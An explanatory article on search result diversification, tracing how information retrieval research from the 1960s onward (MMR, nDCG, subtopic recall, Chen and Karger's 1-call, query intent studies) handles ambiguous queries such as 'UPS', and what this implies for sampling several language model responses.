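# Covering ambiguous user intents with several model responses: lessons from web search

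## One request, many possible intents

Search result diversification means choosing a list of results that serves people who type the same words but want different things. Researchers in information retrieval, the field behind search engines, have worked on this problem since the 1960s. The problem now also arises when a language model returns one or more responses to a short request, since people who type the same request may want different things.

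A good example is the query "UPS", which Clarke, Kolla and colleagues (*Novelty and Diversity in Information Retrieval Evaluation*, 2008) ran on a commercial search engine in late 2007. Some people who type it are tracking a package with the United Parcel Service. Others want to buy an uninterruptible power supply, a battery unit that keeps a computer running through a power cut, and a few are looking for the University of Puget Sound. Clarke and colleagues kept five of the engine's top ten results in their original order: the parcel company's home page, its tracking page, the Wikipedia article on power supplies, the company's chain of shops, and the university's home page. Each is the best result for only some users.

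A user's intent is what they want from a request. The intent share is the fraction of users making the request who have that intent. Clarke and colleagues had no data on the intent shares for "UPS", so they guessed that far more users wanted the parcel company than the university, even in the university's home state of Washington, and that the share for power supplies was somewhere in between.

Their guess is enough to justify the engine's order, including the odd placement of a power-supply article between two parcel pages. Suppose that of 100 people who type "UPS", 70 want the parcel company, 20 want a power supply and 10 want the university. If the first two results are parcel pages and satisfy 55 of the 70, only 15 parcel users are still looking, compared with 20 people who want a power supply, so the power-supply article is the best third result. Once those 20 leave, parcel users are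 the largest group again, so the shops come fourth. If that page satisfies 10 of them, 5 remain, compared with 10 people who want the university, so the university comes fifth.

Requests leave intent open in different ways. The survey *Search Result Diversification* (Santos, Macdonald and Ounis, 2015) illustrates this with three queries. "Bond" is ambiguous because it can mean a debt security, a string quartet or a secret agent, among other things. "James bond" has one meaning but is underspecified, because the user might want books, films or games. "James bond books" is clear. "UPS" is both ambiguous and underspecified, because it has meanings besides the parcel company, and the company's customers want different pages from it.

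Relevance is how well a result, judged alone, serves a given intent. Redundancy is repetition of what earlier results already gave the user, and novelty is its absence. Diversity is how widely a list spreads over the different intents behind the request. A list can be novel or diverse without being both. Five different articles about power supplies are novel but not diverse, while a parcel page, a power-supply page and a university page, each followed by an exact copy, are diverse but half redundant. Copies are common in practice. Clarke and colleagues cite a finding that more than 17% of the documents in one large crawl of US government websites essentially duplicated others. When researchers counted those duplicates as irrelevant, mean average precision, a standard score for ranked lists, fell by 20.2%, according to Setty and Strötgen's lecture slides, *Diversity & Novelty*.

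### Many users, or one user who wants several things

A list of search results may need diversity because readers differ and it is uncertain what a given user wants. This is usually called extrinsic diversity. Diversity is called intrinsic when a single user wants several sides of a subject. *Result Diversification in Search and Recommendation* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) traces both terms to a workshop summary, *Redundancy, Diversity, and Interdependent Document Relevance* (Radlinski, Bennett and Carterette, 2009).

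The query "jaguar" calls for extrinsic diversity because some users mean the car and others the cat. So does a query about the BioNTech and Pfizer vaccine, even though its meaning is clear. In Wu and colleagues' example, a patient wants to know about the vaccine's effects, a doctor about its ingredients and an entrepreneur about the company. *What Qualities Do Users Prefer in Diversity Rankings?* (Chandar and Carterette, 2012) illustrates intrinsic diversity with the query "earthquakes", typed by a user who wants the locations of recent ones. That user needs results that together cover Iran, Algeria, India and Pakistan.

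Researchers do not distinguish intrinsic from extrinsic diversity quite consistently. Chandar and Carterette tie intrinsic diversity to underspecified requests, but Wu and colleagues classify the vaccine query as extrinsic even though it is also underspecified. The cleaner test is whether different people want different aspects or one person wants several. Raman, Bennett and Collins-Thompson use roughly that test in *Toward Whole-session Relevance* (2013), where extrinsic diversity deals with ambiguity across many users and intrinsic diversity with many aspects of one shared theme.

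The distinction matters because a single reader with a broad interest may not mind repetition. Chandar and Carterette showed paid online workers a news article about one aspect of a subject and asked which of two further articles gave the most new information. When one covered the same aspect and the other a new one, workers chose the same aspect 44 times out of 80. A second report on an earthquake, for example, often confirms or corrects the first, which may partly explain this result. Workers clearly preferred two new aspects to one, by 58 choices to 22. The evidence is thin because each comparison used only four topics, but it suggests that a score for this kind of reader should give repeated information some credit.

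### Why ranking by probability of relevance fails

Search systems traditionally order results by the probability ranking principle. The system estimates, as accurately as its data allow, the probability that each document is relevant to the user, then lists the documents from highest probability to lowest. According to the principle, no other order based on the same data can serve the user better.

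As Chen and Karger (2006) point out in *Less is More*, ranking documents by their probability of relevance provably maximises the expected number of relevant documents near the top. But a user may need only one relevant document, and then this principle can do badly. Robertson (1977), in *The Probability Ranking Principle in IR*, showed that the principle holds only under certain assumptions, and that the main problem is that it treats each document independently of the rest.

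*Ranking with Diverse Intents and Correlated Contents* (Li and Zhang, 2013) restates W. S. Cooper's counterexample to the principle. In it, 150 users make the same request. Any one of documents 1 to 9 satisfies 100 of them, and only document 10 satisfies the other 50. The system cannot tell which kind of user is asking, so each of the first nine documents has a 2/3 probability of relevance, and document 10 has a 1/3 probability. The principle therefore puts document 10 last, and 50 users must pass nine useless results to reach it. Moving document 10 to second place would not hurt the other 100, since document 1 has already satisfied them.

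The two orders are optimal for different goals. The principle's order puts more relevant documents in the top two positions, an average of 1.33 per user compared with 1 for the rearranged order. But its top two results satisfy only two thirds of users, while the rearranged top two satisfy everyone. Rearranging also improves the average position of a user's first useful result from 4 to 1.33.

Following an analysis from the early 1990s, Santos and colleagues list two assumptions behind the principle. The first is that the system estimates each probability accurately and with certainty, and the second is that it can do so without regard to the other documents. They link ambiguity to the failure of the first assumption and redundancy to the failure of the second. Cooper's example suggests that ambiguity also breaks the second. The probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3 are exactly right, but they change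 as the user reads. If document 1 did not satisfy the user, the chance that document 2 will help drops from 2/3 to zero, and the chance that document 10 will help rises from 1/3 to certainty. The principle ignores this update. Chen and Karger describe the result as putting "all its eggs in one basket". A system that guesses the wrong meaning of "Trojan horse" (malware or the wooden horse of legend) can repeat the error all the way down the list.

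### How nDCG scores a list

The standard scores for search results rest on the same assumption. *Cumulated gain-based indicators of IR performance* (Järvelin and Kekäläinen, 2002) introduced the most important one here, normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG). nDCG is based on two observations: highly relevant documents are worth more than marginal ones, and a document far down the list is worth less because the user is less likely to reach it.

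The calculation has three steps. Each document first receives a gain, a number for its relevance, often from 0 to 3. The score then divides each gain by a discount that grows with position and adds up the results. Clarke and colleagues use log₂(1 + k) as the discount at position k, which gives 1, 1.585 and 2 for the first three positions:

DCG = g₁/log₂(2) + g₂/log₂(3) + g₃/log₂(4) + …

The final score is this sum divided by the sum for the ideal order, which puts the highest gains first, so a perfect list scores 1.

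Suppose assessors have graded three pages for the query "UPS". The parcel company's home page and an exact copy of it at another address each have a gain of 3, while an article on uninterruptible power supplies has a gain of 1 because fewer users want it.

| Position | Divide by | Copy second | Contribution | Power supply second | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | home page, 3 | 3.00 | home page, 3 | 3.00 |
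| 2 | 1.585 | copy, 3 | 1.89 | power supply, 1 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 2 | power supply, 1 | 0.50 | copy, 3 | 1.50 |
| DCG | | | 5.39 | | 5.13 |
| nDCG | | | 1.00 | | 0.95 |

The list with the useless copy in second place gets a perfect score. The list that serves a second group of users sooner loses 5%, or 26% if the score counts only the top two positions. This problem does not depend on the exact discount. Järvelin and Kekäläinen's original version divides by log₂(k) from position 2 on, so the first two positions count equally, and the better list still scores 0.89.

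Järvelin and Kekäläinen discount documents further down the list partly because the user has already gathered information from earlier ones. But the discount depends only on position, so it reduces the credit for a new document and a copy by the same amount. In Setty and Strötgen's "jaguar" example, a list with three copies of one page and one other page scores the same as a list of four different pages if assessors mark every page relevant. To fix this, Clarke and colleagues proposed α-nDCG, which reduces the credit for a piece of information each time the list repeats it.

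### How a language model samples a response

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it scores every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until the model produces an end marker. Two runs on the same request can therefore differ, and an early difference can change the rest of the response.

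Temperature is a setting that controls how random the draw is. The software divides each score z by the temperature T before the conversion, so that token i has probability

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures make the most likely token more probable, and its probability approaches 1 as the temperature approaches zero. Higher temperatures make the probabilities more even.

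Suppose the meaning a response gives to "UPS" depends on a single random draw, with a 70% probability of the parcel company, 20% of the power supply and 10% of the university. (This is a simplification, since real responses depend on many draws.) Someone then takes five separate samples.

| Temperature | Parcel company | Power supply | University | Chance that five samples cover all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
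| 0.5 | 91% | 7% | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 70% | 20% | 10% | 25% |
| 2 | 52% | 28% | 20% | 49% |

Even at temperature 2, five samples miss at least one meaning about half the time, because each is generated from the same request without the other responses in its input. Four responses about parcels do not make a fifth any less likely, whereas a person writing five answers for five different readers would notice the repetition and choose another meaning. Raising the temperature helps only by making unlikely tokens more likely in every draw, including draws where those tokens are mistakes.

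The model's probabilities also need not match the share of users who have each intent. If 10% of users want the university, the model may give that intent a probability of only 1%. Models also tend to give nearly the same response each time, a problem called mode collapse.

### Choosing pages and generating responses

Both kinds of system need a candidate pool, the larger collection from which they choose what to show. A search engine's pool consists of pages that people have already written. The University of Puget Sound has a home page whether or not the engine ranks it well, and ranking it higher moves another page down. The hard part is recognising which pages serve which intents and deciding how much room each intent deserves.

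A language model has to generate its own pool of responses. The responses it gives to one request, whether in separate samples or in one output, form a response set. If every sample is about parcels, reordering them can't add one about the university. Drawing more samples can help, but it may take many. If each sample has a 10% chance of covering the university, it takes 29 samples to have a 95% chance that at least one does. At the 2% in the table's first row, it takes about 160.

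Unlike a search engine, which can only return existing pages, a model can write new text for each request. One response can name all three meanings of "UPS" and briefly address each. A model can also write several answers in a single output, using the earlier answers as context to make each new one different.

Generated responses are harder to score than search results. Järvelin and Kekäläinen built their ideal list from all the relevant documents for a request, so two engines could be compared against the same standard. Nobody can list every good response a model might write, so nDCG has no fixed ideal to divide by. nDCG also discounts lower-ranked results on the assumption that readers start at the top, but separate samples have no order until someone ranks them.

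## 1964 to 2006: judging the list instead of each document

The idea that a document's value depends on the documents ranked above it is decades older than web search. Goffman (1964) made a mathematical argument for it in *On relevance as a measure*. According to *Relevance*, a history of the concept by Mizzaro (1997), Goffman proved that relevance cannot be a measure in the mathematical sense if it relates the request only to each document separately. It must also depend on the relations among the documents. Relevance does not add up the way weight does. Two copies of an article weigh twice as much as one, but the reader learns nothing more from the second copy.

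Goffman allowed that one document could lower the value of another or raise it, as when an introductory article makes a technical one readable. Mizzaro reports that Brookes assumed in 1980 that earlier documents could only lower the value of later ones, while Tiamiyu and Ajiferuke modelled both effects in 1988.

Boyce (1982), in *Beyond topicality*, proposed splitting retrieval into two stages. The system first collects the documents on the topic, judging each one alone because being on topic does not depend on other documents. It then puts them in the order that informs the user most, which does depend on the other documents. In a passage that Clarke and colleagues quote, Boyce wrote that the first document changes what the user knows, and that the choice of the next one must reflect this. In most of the experiments below, an ordinary search similarly supplies a candidate pool and another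 step reorders it.

### Maximal marginal relevance

Carbonell and Goldstein (1998), in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*, reduced the reordering step to one line. Maximal marginal relevance (MMR) builds a list one document at a time. At each step it takes the document d with the highest value of

λ · sim(d, q) − (1 − λ) · max sim(d, d′),

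where q is the request and the maximum runs over the documents d′ already on the list. The function sim gives the similarity of two texts, often computed from the words they share. A document therefore gains by matching the request and loses by resembling the closest document already chosen. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. At λ = 1 the penalty disappears and MMR gives the ordinary relevance ranking. At λ = 0 the request no longer matters, and MMR picks whichever document least resembles the ones already chosen.

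Suppose the pool for "UPS" holds five pages: the parcel company's home page, its tracking page, an article on power supplies, the University of Puget Sound's home page, and a blog post about the ups and downs of gardening. The parcel company's home page matches the request best, at 0.9, so it comes first at all four settings of λ below. The table gives invented similarities for the other four pages and the resulting MMR scores. At λ = 0.5, the tracking page scores 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.

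| Page | Similarity to request | Similarity to home page | λ = 1 | λ = 0.7 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking page | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.00 | −0.32 |
| Power supplies | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| University | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Gardening post | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Second and third place | | | tracking, power supplies | power supplies, tracking | power supplies, university | gardening, power supplies |

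(The same scores decide third place if no page resembles the second choice more than it resembles the home page.)

Of these four settings, only λ = 0.5 gives each of the three groups of users a page. At 0.3, a blog post that nobody wants ranks second because it resembles nothing else in the pool. Any λ between 0.4 and about 0.67 would have worked here, but that range depends on the invented similarities and would differ for another request.

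Carbonell and Goldstein wanted users to set λ themselves. They suggested starting near 0.3 to survey the material, then rewording the request and raising λ to about 0.7 to concentrate on the most important part. In a pilot study, five undergraduates searched with MMR and with ordinary ranking without being told how either worked. Four picked MMR for a final search task. They preferred MMR for navigating and ordinary ranking for looking at related documents once they had found the right area.

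MMR can also pick sentences for a summary. Carbonell and Goldstein used it to shorten news articles to a quarter or a tenth of their length, and found no significant difference in the share of relevant sentences between λ = 1, 0.7 and 0.3. Removing repetition seems to have sacrificed little relevance there, although about 20 articles may have been too few to detect a modest loss.

The main weakness of MMR is that its formula includes neither the possible intents nor the share of users who have each one. Lecture slides from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, *Novelty & Diversity*, class it as implicit diversification, which compares the contents of documents, whereas explicit diversification starts from a list of things users may want. In the table, the power-supply article ranks above the university's page because its text matches the request better, and it would still do so if most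 users wanted the university. Dang and Croft, whose results the slides reproduce, found that MMR did worst among the diversification methods they compared and attributed this to the missing information about intents.

MMR can also favor a document merely for being different, as it did with the gardening post. Zhai, Cohen and Lafferty described a worse case, in which someone adds a lot of new but irrelevant text to a relevant document the user has already seen. The document still matches the request, and the added text makes it look new, so it may rank high even though it is useless.

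### Subtopic recall and subtopic precision

Zhai, Cohen and Lafferty (2003), in *Beyond Independent Relevance*, set out to measure how well a list covers the parts of a subject, which they called subtopics. Their typical user is a student surveying machine learning who wants documents on each main approach. This user is one person with a broad interest, but their definitions work equally well when the subtopics are the intents of different people.

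Subtopic recall at position K is the share of a request's subtopics that the top K documents cover between them:

S-recall at K = (distinct subtopics covered by documents 1 to K) / (all subtopics of the request).

The search engine's 2007 results for "UPS" were, in order, the company's home page, its tracking page, power supplies, parcel shops and a university. If the three meanings of "UPS" are the subtopics, subtopic recall is 1/3 after the first and second results, 2/3 after the third and fourth, and 1 after the fifth.

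Subtopic precision compares the list with the best one possible:

S-precision at recall r = (fewest documents that could reach r) / (documents this list needs to reach r).

Three pages could cover all three meanings, so the engine's list has a subtopic precision of 3/5 at full recall. If the collection also contained a page explaining all three meanings, one page would be enough, and the same list would score only 1/5. Zhai and colleagues included this comparison because some subjects are harder to cover than others, and even the best possible system may have low recall near the top of its list.

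Both scores count every subtopic equally, so the university matters as much as the parcel company. Repetition lowers the scores mainly by taking up places in the list. Zhai and colleagues therefore added a weighted version of subtopic precision, which penalises a list for each document and again for each subtopic a document mentions, even if an earlier document covered it.

Their test data came from TREC, a series of shared tests of search systems run by the US standards agency NIST. It consisted of 20 topics and 210,158 articles from the *Financial Times*. For each topic, assessors read documents, listed the subtopics and recorded which subtopics each document covered. For the topic "robotics", the subtopics were applications of robots, and the assessors found 35, including spot welding and inventory control. Topics had 7 to 56 subtopics, with an average of 20.

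To rank the articles, Zhai and colleagues estimated each document's novelty from its words. They treated the document as a mixture of general English and the language of the documents already chosen, and took the share of general English as its novelty, N. They then combined novelty with relevance in a formula that amounts to ranking documents by

P(relevant) × (ρ − 1 + N),

where ρ is the cost of showing the user an irrelevant document divided by the cost of showing a relevant but redundant one. Unlike MMR, this formula multiplies relevance by novelty, so a document with no chance of being relevant gets nothing for being new. At ρ = 1.5, a completely new document scores three times as much as an equally relevant one that is completely redundant. At ρ = 5 it scores only 1.25 times as much.

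When the pool contained only relevant documents, the method improved on ordinary ranking at nearly every level of subtopic recall. In the realistic test, which reordered the top 100 results of an ordinary search, it gained almost nothing. Average subtopic precision was 0.332 for the ordinary ranking and 0.339 for the method at ρ = 5. At ρ = 1.5, which gives novelty more weight, it fell to 0.305. A standard technique that adds words from the top results to the request and searches again scored higher than all of these, at 0.344, though it has no novelty component.

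Zhai and colleagues traced the problem to irrelevant documents. Two relevant documents on the same topic are likely to overlap, while an irrelevant one overlaps with neither. Rewarding novelty therefore ranks irrelevant documents higher along with the useful new ones, and the two effects roughly cancel. In another experiment, they gave the system a written description of every subtopic, searched for each separately and chose documents that covered as many as possible. Subtopic precision rose to 0.416, a gain about 12 times that of the novelty method. No real system would have those descriptions, but the result suggests that knowing what users might want helps far more than knowing which documents differ.

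### At least one relevant result

Chen and Karger started from a goal instead of a definition of novelty. If one relevant document is enough for the user, the system should maximise the probability that the top n results contain at least one. Their score for this, 1-call at n, is 1 if any of the top n documents is relevant and 0 otherwise. Researchers now use much the same score for language models under the name pass@k, where k is the number of samples. More generally, k-call requires at least k relevant documents, so a list satisfies 10-call at 10 only if all of its top ten documents are relevant.

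Finding the best possible set of n documents is computationally intractable, so Chen and Karger chose documents one at a time. The first is simply the document most likely to be relevant. For the next, they split the probability of success into two cases:

P(d₁ or d₂ relevant) = P(d₁ relevant) + P(d₁ irrelevant) × P(d₂ relevant, given that d₁ is irrelevant).

Once the system has chosen d₁, only the last factor depends on d₂. The system should therefore assume that d₁ was irrelevant and pick the document most likely to be relevant on that assumption. It fills each later position the same way, assuming that all the earlier documents were irrelevant. A wrong assumption does no harm, because a user who has already found a relevant document does not need the rest. Bookstein had earlier proposed choosing each document based on the user's feedback on the previous ones, whereas Chen and Karger's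 method always assumes that feedback is negative and so does not need to collect it.

Choosing each result as if the earlier ones had failed can produce a diverse list even when diversity isn't an explicit goal. Suppose 80% of people who type "Trojan horse" mean the malware and 20% the legend, and that any page on the right meaning has a 60% chance of satisfying the user. A malware page goes first because it has a 48% chance of success, against 12% for a page on the legend. If it fails, the probability that the user meant malware drops from 80% to 62%, but another malware page is still the better choice, by 37% to 23%. If that fails too, the legend becomes the more likely meaning, and a page about it goes third, with a 37% chance of success against 23% for another malware page.

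Chen and Karger's actual system estimated relevance from word frequencies, without a list of meanings. It added each chosen document to its examples of irrelevant text, which made other documents with similar words look less likely to be relevant. The effect resembles MMR's penalty for similarity, but it follows from the system's goal and needs no λ. Chen and Karger still had to do some tuning, using 150 older TREC topics to decide how heavily each document treated as irrelevant should count.

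They tried it on Google's top 1,000 results for "Trojan horse". Google's top ten covered two meanings, ranking by probability of relevance covered three, and the new method covered five, including an inn in third place. Like MMR, the method doesn't account for how many users want each meaning. For "virus", the first four results were about computer viruses, and a page on West Nile virus came fifth.

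In their main test, on 249 TREC topics, Chen and Karger compared ranking by probability of relevance with two versions of their method. One version treated all earlier documents in the list as irrelevant, while the other, designed to make all of the top ten results relevant, treated all earlier documents as relevant.

| Ranking method | Topics with at least one relevant result in the top ten | Topics with ten relevant results | Average relevant results in the top ten |
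|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of relevance | 79.1% | 2.0% | 3.3 |
| Assume earlier documents irrelevant | 83.5% | 0.4% | 2.7 |
| Assume earlier documents relevant | 67.1% | 8.4% | 3.4 |

Assuming failure increased the number of topics with at least one relevant document by about 11, a statistically significant gain, but lists contained about 0.6 fewer relevant documents on average. This is the same trade-off as in Cooper's example. Chen and Karger's expected metric principle was to decide which score reflects what users need and then rank to maximise its expected value. They accepted that this amounts to teaching to the test, but replied that the test is at fault if a high score does not mean a useful list.

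Two smaller experiments measured diversity more directly. In one, several people had independently judged the same documents for each topic. The average number of judges who found something relevant in the top ten rose from 1.94 to 2.12 for topics with three judges, and from 1.28 to 1.62 for topics with two. These gains are encouraging, but judges who disagree about a document are only a rough stand-in for users who want different things.

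The other experiment used Zhai and colleagues' 20 topics. Chen and Karger's method raised subtopic recall in the top ten from 0.234 to 0.315, well below the 0.465 that Zhai and colleagues' method reached on the same pool. But Zhai and colleagues' ranking already scored 0.464 before any adjustment for novelty. Chen and Karger attributed their lower score to their simple model of word frequencies. The figures support this explanation, because nearly all of the gap between the two systems comes from how well each estimated relevance.

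## 2002 to 2010: working out what searchers mean

Before a search engine can use subtopic descriptions like those of Zhai and colleagues, someone has to find out what people mean by a query and, ideally, how many people mean each thing. Research on this began with the broader question of what kinds of things people want when they search the web.

### Navigational, informational and transactional queries

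Broder argued in *A taxonomy of web search* (2002) that people often search the web for reasons other than a need for information, contrary to what retrieval research had long assumed. He sorted queries into three classes. Someone with a navigational query, such as "american airlines home", wants to reach a particular site. Someone with an informational query, such as "normocytic anemia", wants to read something that is presumably on a web page. Someone with a transactional query wants to do something online, such as shop or download a file.

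Broder estimated the share of each class in two ways, both using the search engine AltaVista. A pop-up survey of random users in 2001 produced 3,190 usable replies. Broder also inspected 400 queries from the engine's log, after removing sexual queries and those not in English.

| Class | Survey | Query log |
|---|---|---|
| Navigational | 24.5% | 20% |
| Informational | about 39% | 48% |
| Transactional | about 36% | 30% |

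Neither method is very reliable. Only about 10% of users answered the pop-up, and they were not typical, since under 1% of their queries were sexual, compared with about 12% in the log. Broder found no simple survey question that separated informational from transactional queries, so he estimated the transactional share by reading 200 users' explanations of what they wanted. In the log, he counted any query that looked neither navigational nor transactional as informational. He described inferring intent from a query as "usually a wild guess". Still, by both methods, fewer than half of queries were informational.

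Rose and Levinson revised the scheme in *Understanding User Goals in Web Search* (2004), after classifying AltaVista queries by hand. They replaced the transactional class with a broader one, "resource", for people who want to obtain something other than information, such as a song or a game. They also divided informational queries by what the searcher wanted: a single answer to a question, advice, a list of options, or anything at all about a subject. They found that navigational queries were less common than people had believed. In *Why Is Web Search So Hard... to Evaluate?*, Rose (2004) gives the variety of goals as one reason web search engines are hard to test.

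Later figures differ a lot from Broder's. In *Determining the informational, navigational, and transactional intent of Web queries* (2008), Jansen, Booth and Spink used software to classify more than 1.5 million queries and found that over 80% were informational, with about 10% in each of the other classes. The software was about 74% accurate. Even if every error were a query wrongly labelled informational, the true share would be about 54%, still above both of Broder's estimates. The queries came from a different engine, Dogpile, and the two studies may also have defined the classes differently.

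### How many pages each intent needs

A navigational query usually has only one right result, apart from other versions of the same site. Broder's example is "haaretz", an Israeli newspaper with a Hebrew edition, an English edition and an American mirror site. A list of Israeli newspapers would be acceptable but worse, since the user would have to click again. People making informational queries often want more than one page. According to a textbook page from the Stanford NLP Group, people researching leukemia typically combine information from several pages, while someone looking for Lufthansa expects the airline's home page first and doesn't want other pages that mention it.

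This affects how many places in a list each intent should get. Suppose 70% of people who type "jaguar" want the carmaker's home page and 30% want to read about the cat. Dividing ten places in proportion would give the carmaker seven, but the home page alone satisfies everyone who wanted it, so the other six are wasted. Giving the carmaker one place and the cat nine would serve the cat readers better and everyone else just as well. The score in *Web Search Evaluation with Informational and Navigational Intents* (Sakai, 2013) therefore gives no credit for a second page that serves the same navigational intent.

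Transactional intents are harder to plan for. Broder noted that shoppers care about prices and quality of service, but this information is usually unavailable to a general search engine. The engine may be able to identify a page as a shop but not judge the shop's quality.

The same query can belong to different classes for different users. Broder listed "Don Knuth" as navigational, because the user was probably looking for the computer scientist's home page, but warned that the examples could have other explanations. Someone else might type the same name to find a biography. Broder expected search engines to answer such queries with a mix of different kinds of results. For "San Francisco", an engine might offer links to hotel reservations, a map and the weather.

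### How test collections hid ambiguity

Researchers could ignore ambiguous requests for a long time because their tests did not include them. In *Ambiguous requests*, Spärck-Jones, Robertson and Sanderson (2007) pointed out that retrieval experiments were based on the assumption that each request stood for a single information need, which experience with search engines had shown to be far from true. They argued that the theory, design and evaluation of search systems all had to account for ambiguity.

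The title of a TREC topic often looks like something a person would type, but a description and a narrative remove the ambiguity by specifying what counts as relevant. One topic from 2007 had the title "Mutual Funds". Its description limited the topic to blogs about the funds' performance and trends, and its narrative excluded investment spam and pure conjecture. A person who types "mutual funds" into a search engine might want to buy one or find out what they are, but a system got no credit for results that met those needs.

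Sanderson (2008), in *Ambiguous queries*, used existing resources to build a test collection that did contain ambiguous queries. Conventional systems could not handle these queries effectively, and some accepted ways of improving search failed on them too. The older tests may therefore have led researchers to overestimate how widely their methods worked.

### How many queries are ambiguous?

Three studies from this period arrived at similar figures by different routes.

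Song, Luo and colleagues (2007) asked people to label queries as ambiguous or not, then trained a classifier on the labels. The classifier agreed with the labels for 87% of queries. They estimated from a real search log that about 16% of queries were ambiguous, but this figure is rough because the classifier's 13% error rate is nearly as large as that share.

Sanderson instead looked up queries from a 2006 log in Wikipedia, whose disambiguation pages list the meanings of a term, and in WordNet, a dictionary database. Santos and colleagues report that over 16% of the sampled queries were ambiguous. Those found in Wikipedia averaged 7.39 meanings and those in WordNet 2.96, probably because Wikipedia includes many more names of people, companies and films. Most of the ambiguous queries were single words, but many were longer, which contradicted the earlier assumption that adding words largely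 removes ambiguity.

The third estimate came from behaviour. Clough, Sanderson and colleagues (2009), in *Multiple Approaches to Analysing Query Diversity*, analysed 14.9 million entries from a month of Microsoft's search log. One of their two measures was click entropy, which is high when clicks on the results of a query are spread over many pages. It is usually defined as

H = −Σ p · log₂(p),

where p is the share of clicks that goes to each page. If everyone clicks the same page, H is 0, and if clicks divide evenly among eight pages, H is 3. Clough and colleagues counted anything above 3 as high. Their other measure was reformulation, which they defined as two queries by the same user within a minute that had at least one word in common. They took this as a sign that the first results had failed to cover what the user wanted.

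Between 9.5% and 16.2% of queries met at least one criterion and might benefit from diversification, depending on how often a query or reformulation had to occur to count. Clough and colleagues considered these lower bounds. Most of these queries met only one criterion. Under the strictest thresholds, 4.6% of all queries had only high click entropy, 4.3% had only reformulations, and 0.6% had both.

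Santos and colleagues describe 16% as a consensus, but the agreement looks partly coincidental because the studies counted different things: human judgments of ambiguity, entries in reference works, and signs that users wanted a range of results. Clough and colleagues found almost no correlation between a query's number of meanings and its click entropy (−0.02 for WordNet and 0.07 for Wikipedia). "Jaguar" and "bank", two standard examples of ambiguity, had entropies of only 2.73 and 1.68.

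The difference between navigational and informational intents helps explain this. If 70% of people who type "UPS" click the parcel company's home page, 20% a page on power supplies and 10% the university's home page, the entropy is only 1.16, even though the query has three unrelated meanings. If a query has one meaning but people's clicks are spread evenly over ten articles, the entropy is 3.32. In the Microsoft log, the high-entropy queries were almost all informational, while over 95% of the low-entropy ones were web addresses or names of organisations. Click entropy therefore seems to detect broad subjects better than ambiguous words.

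None of these figures includes all underspecified queries. Santos and colleagues suggest that many more queries are underspecified, and that almost any query is ambiguous to some extent. The share of queries that count as underspecified depends on how finely one divides what people want.

### Finding the intents behind one query

To decide what to show for an ambiguous query, a search engine needs a list of the possible intents, preferably with how common each one is. *Constructing a Test Collection with Multi-Intent Queries* (Song, Qi and colleagues, 2010) compared several ways to get this information, using 50 queries. One was "TREC", which can mean the retrieval conference, the Texas Real Estate Commission or an equestrian sport.

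The simplest source is a fixed directory of topics. Agrawal and colleagues used categories from the Open Directory Project, a catalogue of websites edited by volunteers. For each query, they asked seven paid online workers which of a classifier's three most likely categories was closest, and used the votes to estimate intent shares. The workers disagreed on 70% of queries. But seven votes can only give shares in steps of 14%, and the workers were guessing what somebody else meant. A directory also can't separate intents within a category. For example, the real estate commissions of Texas and Tennessee would probably fall in the same one.

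Wikipedia's disambiguation pages are more specific but don't show what share of searchers has each intent. The page for "TREC" supplied four intents but missed the Tennessee commission, which was the second most popular.

Users' own reformulations of a query can show what they meant. If many people type "UPS" and then "UPS battery", some of them evidently wanted a power supply. The organisers of TREC's first diversity test, in 2009, grouped related queries using shared clicks and other data, and wrote three to eight subtopics for each topic. They fixed these lists before assessors read any documents. The list for "kcs" omitted King's College School, so assessors had to mark pages about the school as irrelevant.

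Reformulations are also a poor guide to how common each intent is, because satisfied users have no reason to search again. Suppose that of 100 people who type "UPS", 70 want the parcel company and 10 the university. If the results fail 5 of the parcel users and all 10 of the university users, and those 15 people search again, the university will appear twice as popular as the parcel company. The 2009 test avoided this problem by treating all subtopics as equally likely.

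Click logs give more direct evidence of shares. Song, Qi and colleagues had assessors label each clicked page with the intents it served, then estimated the share of intent i as

share of i = (clicks on pages serving i + 1) / (the same sum added up over all intents).

The extra 1 keeps an intent with no recorded clicks from getting a share of zero. If four intents have 70, 20, 10 and 0 clicks, their estimated shares are about 68%, 20%, 11% and 1%.

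The main weakness of click logs is that people can only click what the engine shows them. Nearly all the top results for "java" concern the programming language, so the log contains few clicks from people interested in the island. To reduce this bias, Song, Qi and colleagues added clicks from the queries that users typed next in the same session. Click counts still give too much weight to intents that lead users to click more. If half of users want a home page and click once, while the other half want to read about a subject and click three times, the readers will account for 75% of clicks.

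Song, Qi and colleagues also tried estimating each meaning's share of searches from the web itself, assuming that people publish more about subjects that interest more people. In a collection of about five million English pages, 71,405 contained all the words "text", "retrieval" and "conference", and 238,175 contained "texas", "real", "estate" and "commission". This method needs no search log, but a page can contain all those words without being about the Text Retrieval Conference or the Texas Real Estate Commission, and what people publish may differ from what they search for.

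Human assessors can find intents that the other sources miss. While judging pages for the query "TREC", they added 20 intents to Wikipedia's four. But they could find only intents that appeared in the pages they were given, which came from two commercial search engines. They also couldn't tell how many users wanted each intent. The work was slow, with seven assessors spending 543 hours on the 50 queries, or nearly 11 hours per query.

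With a shorter list of intents, some rankings were harder to tell apart, and leaving out popular intents made the estimated shares less accurate. Using estimated shares instead of equal ones also changed which rankings scored best.

### Intents inside other intents

A longer list of intents is not always better, because its entries may overlap. At least three of the 24 intents for "TREC" concern the same equestrian sport: "TREC-UK sport of TREC", "trec horse rider" and "BHS TREC sport". Subtopic recall counts every intent equally, so a search engine would score as much for covering these three as for covering three unrelated organisations.

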